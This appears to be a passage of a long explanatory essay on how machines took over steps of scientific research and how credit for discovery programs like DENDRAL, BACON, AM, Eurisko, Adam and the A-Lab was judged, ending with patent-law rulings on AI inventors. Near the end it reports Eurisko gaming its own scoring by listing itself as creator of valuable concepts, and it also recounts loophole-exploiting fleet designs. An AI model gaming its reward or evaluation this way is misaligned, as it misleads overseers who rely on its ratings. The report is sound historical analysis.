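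Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate whether AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It finds that the software probably has, which would favour acceleration if AI systems did the research. It measures effort by the number of human researchers, but AI companies also bought far more computing power for experiments over the same years. To the extent that progress came from those experiments, adding machine researchers without adding computers would achieve less than the estimate implies.

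## How calculation, measurement and proof were automated in science

In several sciences, machines have completely replaced the trained people who did one part of the research, whereas no chip-design program replaced the designers. Historians have documented this replacement especially well for calculation by hand, the search for particle tracks in photographs, the reading of DNA, and the checking of cases in a mathematical proof. In all four cases the science kept growing, so the history seems to support the view that scientists will adapt to AI in the same way.

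### Human computers

Until about 1945, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. *When Computers Were Human*, Grier's history of the occupation, begins with three French astronomers who calculated the orbit of Halley's Comet before its return in 1758. By the Second World War, the work had a hierarchy. At the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, senior women with college-level mathematics wrote "plans of computation" (Women's eNews, *Women Were First Computer Programmers*, 2012), which other women carried out.

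The laboratory employed about 200 women to calculate firing tables, which gunners used to aim. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) quotes an account of the method by Kathleen McNulty, one of these computers. She had to find the shell's position at every tenth of a second of its flight, using an equation with about fifteen multiplications and a square root. The shell wobbled near the speed of sound, so she might use steps of a hundredth of a second at those speeds. She checked her results every four lines with a standard formula. According to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*, one trajectory took between twenty minutes and several days, depending on the equipment, and a whole table took about a month.

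The Army paid for an electronic machine, ENIAC, to do this arithmetic. When its builders showed it to the public in February 1946, the *New York Times* reported that it had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would have taken a trained man several weeks. Light points out that the 15 seconds left out the time women had spent setting switches and plugging in cables to set up the problem. This matters little for a firing table, because one set-up serves for many trajectories, but the set-up could easily take longer than the calculation for a problem solved only once.

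The new job was setting up problems, and the laboratory chose six women from among its best human computers to do it. They had to work out how to program ENIAC from its wiring diagrams, and they came to know the machine so well that they could trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube. Their first large problem came from two physicists at Los Alamos who wanted to know whether a thermonuclear bomb was feasible. It needed a million punched cards, and ENIAC could store so little that the women had to print intermediate results and punch them onto new cards.

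The War Department's press releases credited two engineers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, and the Army's liaison officer, Herman Goldstine, but did not mention the women. When the Army used a well-known photograph of ENIAC in a recruitment advertisement, it cropped the women out.

Employers had separated calculation from engineering and given it a lower grade before ENIAC or any other machine could do it. Earlier, men had calculated the firing tables in the First World War, and before the Second, young engineers in industry had done such calculations as part of their training. A 1942 memorandum from NACA, the US aeronautics research agency, explains that it gave this work to women because its engineers felt that repetitive calculation wasted their education. The engineers also admitted that the women were faster and more accurate. This separation probably made calculation easier to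 automate, since the plans of computation already set out each step.

Most of the 200 women did not become programmers. After the war, agencies closed projects or filled the remaining jobs with returning servicemen. The Mathematical Tables Project had more than 300 human computers in 1940, half of them working with pencil and paper. By the 1960s, machines were doing nearly all such work, according to the Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's book.

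### Bubble-chamber photographs

A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid just above its boiling point, in which a passing particle leaves a trail of bubbles. Physicists photographed the trails from several angles to find out which particles had collided and what the collisions had produced. The chambers soon produced far more film than physicists could study. Galison (1992), in *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, writes that the number of photographs rose from thousands to millions during the late 1950s and 1960s, and that "armies" of technicians and scanners joined the physicists to sort through them.

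A scanner looked at projected film and picked out the events worth measuring. Someone then measured the curves, and a physicist worked out the momentum of each particle by moving points on a plot of a sphere until energy and momentum balanced. An experienced physicist could solve only a few of these plots a day.

Laboratories disagreed about how much of this to automate. Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) contrasts Luis Alvarez, who led the bubble-chamber group at Berkeley, with Lew Kowarski, who ran data handling at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Alvarez thought people were better at recognising patterns than anything engineers could build into a computer, and he designed his system around human operators.

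1. A scanner found an interesting event on the film.
2. An operator pointed a measuring machine at each track, and the machine followed the track and recorded its coordinates.
3. A computer program reconstructed the tracks in three dimensions and tested which combinations of particles would conserve energy and momentum.
4. If more than one combination fitted, a physicist chose between them.

Kowarski wanted to remove people from the process one function at a time. His laboratory worked on a device, named after Paul Hough and Brian Powell, that swept a small spot of light across the whole film and recorded the position of every dark point. A program then had to decide which points belonged to the same track, which was difficult because the film also contained scratches and unrelated tracks that crossed the interesting ones. At first, people marked a rough path for the program to search, and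 developers tried to rely on this guidance less and less.

Alvarez's arrangement worked very well for its time. By 1968 Berkeley's two latest measuring machines had measured one and a quarter million events in a year, while people still looked at the photographs first. Physicists eventually reached Kowarski's goal another way, by developing wire chambers and other detectors that send electronic signals straight to a computer, so there were no photographs left to scan. CERN's *Scanning table* (1960), a catalogue entry for one of the old tables, notes that the process is now electronic and much faster. A forecaster in 1965 who asked only whether computers would learn to read photographs as well as people could have answered correctly and still been wrong about what would happen to the scanners' jobs.

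Separating the scanning from the physics could also make unexpected discoveries easier to miss. In 1956 Alvarez and his colleagues were still scanning their own film when they noticed muons, a kind of heavy electron, that left tracks of nearly equal length, all longer than the usual decay would produce. This led them to discover that a muon can make hydrogen nuclei fuse. The professional scanners who took over later were trained to recognise events that physicists had already called interesting, and might well have passed over these tracks. Even the physicists ignored many examples at first, because a small gap between two tracks made them look unrelated.

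Computers sometimes improved the physicists' judgement as well as saving them time. Particle physicists look for bumps in graphs of their data, since a bump may be a new particle. One Berkeley program produced a hundred graphs from random numbers and a smooth curve. The group mixed the real graph in with these and voted on which bumps looked significant. The first physicist to try this had been confident of his bump, but he picked two of the random graphs and dismissed the rest, including his own.

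Alvarez alone received the *Nobel Prize in Physics 1968*, and the citation named the data analysis as well as the chamber. The *Award ceremony speech* credited "Alvarez and his assistants" with the scanning and measuring instruments. His group was fairly generous with credit by the standards of the day, as technicians signed its papers on how to build the chambers. Scanners received less credit. Light reports that, until the 1950s, published pictures from an earlier photographic method carried the name of the woman who had scanned them, but later publications carried the name of the laboratory's leader.

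### DNA sequencing

In the method Frederick Sanger published in 1977, a laboratory worker made many partial copies of a strand of DNA, each ending at a known letter (A, C, G or T). An electric current then pulled the copies through a gel, the shortest ones fastest. This left a ladder of bands in four columns on film, and the worker read the sequence by eye from bottom to top. In 1984 Bart Barrell's group in Cambridge published the sequence of the Epstein–Barr virus, which was about 172,000 letters long and one of the longest then known. The human genome has about three billion letters, more than 17,000 times as many.

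In 1986 Leroy Hood's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology reported a machine that read DNA sequences. Each DNA letter had a different coloured dye, and a detector recorded the colours as copies of the DNA passed a laser. People still prepared the DNA and loaded the gel. By the late 1990s, machines that used 96 thin glass tubes instead of a gel also did most of the loading.

Around 1990, planners of the Human Genome Project put the cost of sequencing at a few dollars for each finished letter. The best-known cost figures, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, start in 2001, when machines were already doing the reading. DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* gives the first and last figures in that series as more than $95 million for a human genome in 2001 and $525 in 2022. A dollar therefore paid for less than one letter in 1990, about 32 letters in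 2001 and nearly six million in 2022. The sequencing company Illumina claimed in 2022 that a single new machine could read more than 20,000 human genomes a year. Front Line Genomics reports that the company also claimed a cost of as little as $200 per genome as of 2024.

The steepest fall began in 2008, when laboratories switched to machines that read very many short fragments at once. NHGRI assumes that the older machines read pieces of 500 to 600 letters and had to cover the genome six times. It assumes that the most common new ones read pieces of 75 to 150 letters and had to cover it 30 times, producing five times as much data. Fitting these short pieces together is manageable because researchers can line them up against an existing human genome. For a species without such a reference, the machines would have to read more.

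NHGRI's figures cover the cost of only one step of the research. They leave out quality control, project management, the development of new software, and all the later analysis, including assembling the sequence, finding variants and interpreting the results. The geneticist Elaine Mardis titled a 2010 article *The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?* At those prices, making sequencing free would cut the total cost by only 1%, an example of Amdahl's law. Biologists who could program became much more valuable, and bioinformatics grew into a profession.

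Sanger shared a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his method of sequencing DNA. In 2001 the publicly funded genome project's main paper listed its authors by sequencing centre, and the public mostly heard about Francis Collins and Craig Venter, the leaders of the two competing projects. The technicians who read gels by eye before that work was automated had seldom been famous.

### The four-colour theorem

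Mathematicians resisted automation most openly, because a person is supposed to be able to follow a proof. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976, using a computer that ran for more than 1,000 hours, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

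Appel and Haken explain that they assumed there was a smallest map that needs five colours and looked for a contradiction. In 1879 Alfred Kempe had correctly shown that no country in such a map can have fewer than five neighbours. Appel and Haken then needed a list of small arrangements of countries. The list had to be "unavoidable", meaning that every remaining map contains at least one arrangement on it, and each arrangement had to be "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest five-colour map.

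People found the unavoidable list by a kind of bookkeeping. Give each country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. If the map has *V* countries and *E* borders, and no more than three countries meet at any point, then *E* = 3*V* − 6. Each border makes two countries neighbours, so the total charge is

$$\sum (6-k) = 6V - 2E = 6V - 2(3V-6) = 12$$

Only countries with five neighbours start with a positive charge. Each of them then gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. The total is still 12, so some country must end up positive. If that country has five neighbours, it kept some of its charge, so it touches another country with five or six. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, and two of those six must touch. A country with eight or more can never receive enough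 to become positive. So every such map contains a country with five neighbours next to one with five or six.

That list has only two arrangements, but nobody could show that they were reducible. So Appel and Haken kept changing the rules for moving charge until they had a list of about 1,500 larger arrangements that were reducible. To test each one, a program went through all the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it. Each extra country in the ring roughly triples the number of colourings, so people could not have done this by hand in any reasonable time.

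The program did more than mechanical work. Appel and Haken write that computer experiments perfected some of the proof's crucial ideas. In another account, they recalled that their program began to combine the tricks they had given it into strategies they would not have thought of. But they had set its goal and written its rules, and the theorem became known by their names. John Koch, a graduate student who worked on the programs, co-authored one of the two main papers but is much less famous.

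### Objections to the proof, and machine-checked proofs

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey the whole computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. He saw it as a traditional proof with a gap filled by the result of an experiment. Other critics thought it lacked structure and elegance, as *Proofs Versus Experiments* recounts. The mathematician William Thurston later attributed the controversy to people's desire to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was. He thought few people really doubted it.

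Thurston's point has held up better than the worry about correctness, which turned out to have a remedy. Human checking was also less reliable than the objection assumed. Kempe had published a complete proof that readers could follow, yet Percy Heawood did not find the mistake in it until 11 years later. When Haken's son lectured on the 1976 proof, he found that older listeners distrusted the computer, while younger ones distrusted the hundreds of pages worked out by hand.

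In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof of the four colour theorem with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier then wrote out the whole argument, including the parts people had done by hand, in a form that the proof checker Coq could verify line by line. He finished in 2005 and published an account in 2008. A sceptic now has to trust only a fairly small checking program and the statement of the theorem, rather than 1,500 separate computations and the hand-drawn diagrams. This gives much stronger grounds for believing the result, but it doesn't help a reader understand why four colours are enough.

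Checking also became the bottleneck for other long proofs. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. They told the journal they were 99% certain the proof was right, but they could not vouch for the computer calculations. Hales and a large team then spent more than a decade on a version that proof-checking software could verify.

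Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, believes computers should get credit for their work, and he has gone further than Appel and Haken in giving it. Since around 1990 he has listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "3B1", the AT&T model he was using at the time. He kept the name when he replaced the machine, and some papers list Ekhad alone.

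Much of that work consists of proving formulas by methods that Zeilberger and others had devised. The program produces a short expression, and anyone can confirm the formula by checking that the expression satisfies an equation. Ekhad is an instrument on most definitions, since a person fixed both the goal and the method. Its authorship is a well-known exception to the custom of leaving software off the list of authors, and does not depend on whether the software is an agent. Very few mathematicians have followed Zeilberger in crediting software this way. If a reader found an error, Zeilberger would have to answer for it, not Ekhad.

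### What recurs, and for whom

Machines automated some of the tasks of physicists, geneticists and mathematicians, but those professions survived. Human computers lost their whole profession because it consisted only of calculation, and the same was nearly true of film scanners. Drafters were in a similar position when engineers began to draw with CAD software. People often say that machines automate tasks and not professions, but whether that is true depends on who counts as a member of the profession, and the people who kept their jobs tend to be the ones who decide that.

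Each time, automation shifted the bottleneck to other work, which the same people could not always do. Goldstine told Light that hardware had been the important thing at first, and that software became the bottleneck once the machines worked. At Berkeley, choosing which graphs to plot had been a valued skill because plotting by hand was tedious. Once a program could print hundreds of graphs, a physicist only had to look through them for interesting features.

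Opinions about what counted as skilled work later changed, sometimes unfairly. Looking back, Goldstine called computing "subhuman" because it used so few of people's abilities, and he thought this was basically why engineers had chosen to mechanise it, although McNulty and her colleagues had been solving nonlinear differential equations. Programming rose in status from clerical work for women to a well-paid, mostly male occupation, even though early programmers needed a close knowledge of the hardware and later ones did not.

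### Why the forecast depends on a condition

When earlier machines took over a step in research, something else became scarce and researchers moved to that work. They could do so because each machine was confined to its own step. ENIAC could calculate a trajectory, but people had to decide which gun needed a table. With sequencing machines, people still have to choose the patient and work out what a mutation means. We can expect the same pattern with AI only if there are steps it cannot do.

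The electronic computer was a general machine, and people still found other work as it took over arithmetic, then much of the coding, then the measurement of film and the checking of cases. That is some reason to expect the pattern to continue with AI. But before the computer could take over a new step, somebody had to describe that step exactly in a program. The ENIAC operators did this for ballistics, the Berkeley programmers for particle tracks, bioinformaticians for fragments of DNA, and Gonthier for a proof. Writing such descriptions was a large part of the new work that appeared in each episode. AI systems that write programs have begun to do this too, so the work people most often moved into is no longer clearly beyond what machines can do.

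The time between steps also matters. The ENIAC operators learned to program in 1945, and FORTRAN automated much of the coding 12 years later. An operator who needed two years to learn the job would have had ten years to use what she learned. If FORTRAN had arrived after two years, she would have had no time to use it, although each change would still have fitted the pattern.

The older episodes cannot settle whether AI systems are confined in the same way, but they suggest what to look for, such as whether any steps still need a person after several generations of AI systems, and how soon machines can do new kinds of work.

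### How the choice of cases weakens the lesson

The four episodes are also a biased sample. Engineers first automate the steps they can isolate and describe exactly, so almost any machine with a long history will have performed only one step. Early programs meant to form hypotheses were much less successful, and they seldom appear in lists like this. The past therefore contains few examples of the situation that matters most for AI, in which a machine takes over several connected steps, including the choice of method.

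All four sciences were also growing. Governments paid for larger accelerators and for the genome project, and cheaper sequencing created demand for more of it. People find new work more easily in a field whose budget is rising, whatever the machines can do. People would also be less likely to tell the story of a field that shrank after automation, because it would be less inspiring.

People who did well are better represented in the surviving records. Light cites the historian Margaret Rossiter's "Matilda effect", in which people at the top of a hierarchy get repeated publicity and their subordinates soon drop out of the record. Historians have recovered the names and careers of the six women who programmed ENIAC, but we know much less about what happened to the rest of the 200. CERN's *Tracing particles* quotes a former scanner, Madeleine Znoy, who remembers scanning as "true detective work"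 and later had jobs with two other experiments. Her account is good evidence that scanners could find other jobs, but a scanner who lost her job and left physics would be much less likely to appear on the laboratory's anniversary website.

Finally, the episodes are not independent. The machine in the first and last was the electronic computer, and the other two relied heavily on it. Together, the episodes are closer to one long case, the spread of programmable computers through science, than to four separate confirmations of a rule.

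## Programs built to make discoveries, from DENDRAL to robot laboratories

The machines that replaced human computers and film scanners took over steps that people had already described exactly. Since the 1960s, a few researchers have tried to automate forming hypotheses and deciding whether they are true, which those machines left to people. They presented their programs as doing science rather than just helping scientists. Later examination usually showed that people had contributed more to the results than the first reports suggested, though the amount varied greatly between programs.

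### DENDRAL and Meta-DENDRAL

DENDRAL began at Stanford University in 1965. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was involved in a NASA mission to look for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds not catalogued in any library. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a scientific problem on which to study how people get from data to hypotheses. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, described the program as solving "scientific induction problems", in which it had to find the most plausible structure for an unknown molecule.

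The data came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into pieces and sorts the charged pieces by mass. DENDRAL worked in three stages.

1. Plan: use chemists' rules to infer from the data which groups of atoms the molecule must or cannot contain.
2. Generate: list every remaining arrangement of the atoms exactly once.
3. Test: predict how each candidate would break up, and rank the candidates by how well the predictions fit the data.

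Two compounds can both consist of a chain of five carbon atoms with ten hydrogens and one oxygen, but have the oxygen attached to the middle carbon in the first and to the carbon next to the end in the second. Such molecules tend to break beside the carbon that carries the oxygen, so the first compound gives many pieces of mass 57, and the second gives pieces of mass 43 and 71. The program can easily distinguish the two, but only after a chemist has given it the rule for where such molecules break.

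In *DENDRAL*, a history of the program they built, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) acknowledge how much it relied on chemists' knowledge. When the team first showed the program to Carl Djerassi, an authority on mass spectrometry, he "saw how stupid the program was". The team asked him what he knew about the problem that was missing from the program, and chemists from his laboratory then worked with a programmer almost daily. Encoding their knowledge took thousands of hours. Lederberg had also invented the method for listing every structure without repeats, something no chemist had done before. The builders' main conclusion was that a program performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge people put into it.

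The full program rivalled non-specialist chemists on the families of compounds it covered. The team also ran it on the data in about a dozen published papers. It often found other structures that fitted the data, but further data showed that the chemist had been right in all but one case. Few chemists ever used the program. A problem had probably been easy if the program returned only a handful of candidates, and was still unsolved if it returned a thousand.

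Meta-DENDRAL learned the rules of fragmentation from the spectra of known compounds. In 1976 the team published rules the program had found for three families of steroids in a chemistry journal. People had chosen the families and decided which kinds of break the program would consider. The team's basic theory of fragmentation, for example, ruled out breaking double bonds or more than three bonds. But nobody had given Meta-DENDRAL the rules themselves, so it had a better claim to a discovery than DENDRAL did.

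### BACON

BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, looked for laws in tables of numbers. Its three main rules were to state a law when a quantity is constant, to try the ratio of two quantities when they rise together, and to try their product when one rises as the other falls. The table applies these rules to three imaginary planets, with *D* for a planet's distance from the sun and *P* for the time it takes to orbit it.

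| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and finds, in its third step, that *D*³/*P*² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

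In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had done the hard part before the program started. Kepler spent years trying to explain the planets by regular solids and musical harmonies. Anyone who supplies a column headed "distance from the sun" has already decided that the sun is at the centre, that distance and period are the quantities to compare, and that everything else can be left out. Going from two columns to 20 raises the number of pairs to compare from one to 190, even before the program forms any ratios.

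Simon had helped show how easy the last step was. He and Yulin Qin gave students the two columns without saying what the numbers meant, and some of them found the law in a single session. Simon saw this as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem solving, while the critics took it to mean that BACON had been given an ordinary problem. Both are right about the step they describe. BACON's builders said it covered only one part of discovery, and they wrote other programs for other parts, but the phrase "a program rediscovered Kepler's law" suggests that BACON did much more.

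### AM and Eurisko

AM, the subject of Douglas Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, had no set problem to solve. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. But Johnson writes that after about 200 discoveries, the share of worthwhile ones fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

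AM's route to numbers shows why its critics looked at the representation. Lenat had defined two lists as equal if both are empty, or if both have a first item, those items match, and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting "those items match" makes the definition true whenever the lists have the same length, so a small change to the text produces the idea of counting. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examined the next step, in which a rule replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that any list of three things became "T, T, T". In Haase's view, Lenat made a connection that the program had not when he named these lists "Numbers". The rule never fired again, because it could do nothing with its own output.

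In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat largely accepted this point about the representation. He had written AM's concepts in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so altering a few lines of a useful mathematical definition often gave another useful one. But when he altered heuristics in the same way, the results were almost always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown asked "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries. Ritchie and Hanna, in *AM* (1984), complained that the program's techniques were obscure, though its performance was impressive.

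In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich counted three successive explanations of AM's success and failure from Lenat and his co-authors, none of them rigorously tested. He suspected that AM's operations produced so many interesting concepts that almost any search would find some. At Carnegie Mellon University, Weimin Shen had applied a set of operations by brute force, without altering definitions, and had found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms. If Dietterich was right, Lenat was wrong about LISP, but AM's success still came mostly from what Lenat had put into it.

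Eurisko, AM's successor, could also modify its own heuristics. Lenat entered it in a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. He gave it 146 concepts from the game, a way to simulate battles, and a starting fleet of 20 large ships, close to what most human players would bring. Eurisko ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. It won easily, and won again the next year under new rules.

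Some of Eurisko's designs exploited loopholes in the rules. One rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit on the crew made no difference. Lenat didn't claim that the program had learned anything about real naval warfare.

Lenat was also open about his own part. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he removed heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He put the credit at "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and said that neither could have won alone. The split is his impression, and measuring it would require running the program without his corrections. That may now be possible, because the source code of both AM and EURISKO has turned up in public archives, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

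### Adam

The robot scientist Adam could test its hypotheses on living cells of baker's yeast. Ross King and colleagues built it at Aberystwyth University in Wales and described it in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Biologists knew that yeast must make certain enzymes, because it carries out the reactions those enzymes speed up, but they did not know which genes were responsible. Adam worked in a cycle to identify those genes.

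1. It picked one of these "orphan" enzymes from a logical model of the yeast's chemistry.
2. It searched databases for genes that produce the same enzyme in other species, and then for similar genes in yeast. Each match became a hypothesis.
3. It took yeast strains that each lacked one candidate gene and grew them with and without chemicals that should make a difference if the hypothesis was right.
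4. It measured their growth, tested the difference statistically, and used the result in choosing what to do next.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. King and colleagues reported that 12 hypotheses with no earlier evidence passed a test at the 5% level. If all 20 had been wrong, we would expect about one to pass by chance. The team then searched the literature by hand and found that others had already published strong evidence for six of the 20, so those enzymes weren't orphans. Adam's database was incomplete. The team also confirmed by hand the result it considered most interesting, which linked three genes to one enzyme.

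King and colleagues themselves raised the main objection, which is that Adam arguably found nothing new because the knowledge was already implicit in the way they had set up the problem. They connected this with Ada Lovelace's remark in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. They accepted that the new knowledge was modest, but pointed out that it helped with a roughly 50-year-old puzzle.

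This is a fair reply, because Adam could run experiments, and BACON and AM could not. The list of candidate genes followed from the model and the databases, but whether a strain would grow did not, so Adam tested it by growing the strain. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, similarly credit Adam with knowledge that no person had supplied, but note that its builders had already engineered the model of the organism, the tests, the range of hypotheses and the hardware.

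### The A-Lab

In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that in 17 days a robot laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. The targets came from databases of materials that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to bake them, and robots did the work. Another program compared the X-ray pattern of each product with the pattern expected for the target. If too little of the target had formed, the system tried another recipe.

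Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-analysed the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in many cases it had made a known compound. The predictions assumed that each element sits in its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have almost the same X-ray pattern, apart from some weak extra peaks in the ordered one. A chemist would look for these peaks and treat their absence as a sign of the known, disordered compound, but the automatic analysis often accepted the match with the predicted, ordered one.

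Ceder acknowledged that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but said the point was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did mix, bake and measure for 17 days, choosing new recipes after failures, and the re-analysis doesn't contradict that. It concerns the judgements of whether each product was the target and whether the target was new. The A-Lab's builders had used databases to settle the second question before the run, and this hidden contribution seems to have been wrong in many cases.

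### Listing what was fixed before the run

People often credit a program with what its builders put in. A practical test is to list everything that was fixed before the run, along with anything people did during it, and ask whether a competent person or a simple exhaustive search could get from that list to the result by routine work. Asking only whether the result follows from the list would deny credit to every program, since everything a program does follows from its code and input. Theorems follow from axioms in the same way, and we still credit mathematicians with them.

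| System | Fixed before the run | Done by people during the run | Does the result follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | Notation, listing method, rules of fragmentation | Interpreting data and adding limits | Yes, though the full list can include structures a chemist missed |
| BACON | The relevant columns of clean numbers | Little | Yes, in a few steps |
| AM | 115 concepts, heuristics, LISP definitions | Naming concepts | Largely, if brute force finds the same concepts |
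| Eurisko | Game rules, 146 concepts, simulator, starting fleet | Removing and rewarding heuristics | No, the final fleet was very unlike the first |
| Adam | Model of yeast, databases, type of experiment | Supplying materials | The hypotheses do, the measurements do not |
| A-Lab | Targets and their supposed novelty, published recipes | Routine laboratory support | The claim of novelty does, the measurements do not |

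Researchers can check some of these answers by experiment. Shen's program replaced a clever search with a simple one and found many of the same concepts. Someone could also add irrelevant columns to BACON's data and measure how long the program takes to find the law.

The test can be too harsh if we apply it only to machines. A doctoral student also starts with a supervisor's question, established methods and a working laboratory, and the thesis may follow from them fairly predictably. If the list shows that a program contributed little, the fair comparison is with a person who started from the same list.

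### Moving the standard after a success

Critics can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a success by raising the standard afterwards. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck described how, whenever a computer did something that had seemed to need intelligence, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Similarly, drug companies later used DENDRAL's methods for matching molecular structures to search their libraries of compounds, and hardly anyone would call such a search scientific reasoning.

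The published exchange over Adam is a harder case. In a 2009 letter to *Science*, the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams allowed that machines might contribute to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which solves problems within an accepted framework, but they saw no way for machines to bring about a scientific revolution. That may have been true, but King and colleagues had claimed only modest knowledge, and almost no working scientist has started a revolution either. But there is no evidence that Anderson and Abrahams had ever held a lower standard, and standards can seem to shift when different critics apply different ones.

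Changing the standard is sometimes justified. Before AM, finding the primes from set theory might have seemed a reasonable sign of mathematical creativity. If brute force can reach logarithms from a similar start, that sign was less reliable than people thought, whether a person or a machine uses the brute force. A change is suspicious when the only reason for it is that a machine has succeeded. Builders can also shift the standard by falling back on a weaker claim. The A-Lab's paper had "novel materials" in its title, which is a stronger claim than that the robots worked.

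The best protection is to agree beforehand on what would count. Wei and colleagues propose a "Nobel-Turing Test", which an AI system would pass by making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. This standard is so high that nearly every human scientist would fail it, so we cannot use it to judge whether a system does ordinary research.

### What carries over to AI agents

The builders' contributions to these programs can be listed because each program worked in one domain, used a handmade representation, and chose from a closed list of actions. Adam could grow yeast and measure it but could not decide that sequencing a gene would be more informative. An AI agent with a command line can read about an unfamiliar method, write a program for it and run it, without anyone first translating the problem into a special notation. The recent runs by Gusev and Bernal Neira, for example, started from little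 more than a topic, a collection of papers and computing tools. The older programs' dependence on their builders is therefore poor evidence that today's agents can do only what somebody arranged for them.

But the human contribution to the agents' results is harder to identify. DENDRAL's chemists could point to the rules they had supplied, whereas nobody can list what a language model has learned from millions of documents. This learning probably helps agents get past AM's limits, which Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed in 1987 on the lack of a "massive fraction of consensus reality". Text contains a good deal of that. But an agent can also reproduce a result from an obscure paper without anyone recognising it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a screening of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in which 13 of the graded solutions were correct and meaningful, and most of those were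 rediscoveries.

Wei and colleagues suggest that journals may eventually require complete records of what an agent did, including its code and tool use. Such records would show corrections like the ones Lenat made each morning, but not what the model had already learned, so researchers would still have to search the literature, as King's team did for Adam.

These failures of judgement can occur whether or not a system has a fixed list of actions. During one run of Eurisko, Lenat noticed that the rating of a new heuristic kept rising although the heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for the most valuable concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Any system that rates its own results can go wrong like this, and one with more available actions can do so in more ways.

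## How patent offices, courts, journals and engineering boards decide who did the work

Outside experts needed months or years to work out what AM and the A-Lab had contributed to their own results. Patent offices, courts, journals and engineering boards have to decide such questions routinely. Nearly all have ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor, an author or the engineer in charge. They find it harder to decide whether a person who used AI did enough to qualify for one of those roles.

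### Patents and the idea in the inventor's mind

In American patent law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming "a definite and permanent idea" of the whole invention as it will work in practice. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiment, so a general goal or a research plan is not enough. Of the four parts of research, inventorship depends mostly on the method, meaning the particular solution, and little on the goal or routine execution.

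Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested whether an inventor has to be a person by applying for patents in several countries with his AI system, DABUS, named as the inventor. The patents were for a food container and a flashing emergency light. South Africa, which does not examine whether an invention deserves a patent, granted him one in 2021. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that only natural persons can be inventors. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023, and also rejected Thaler's argument that owning the machine entitled him to the patents. It said the case might well have gone differently if he had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Neither court investigated how much DABUS had done, since both could decide the case on Thaler's own account.

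These cases left open when a person who uses an AI system counts as the inventor. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance requiring a significant human contribution to every claim in a patent. The office adopted the *Pannu* factors, a three-part test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. Merely giving an AI system a problem would probably not qualify someone as an inventor, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might.

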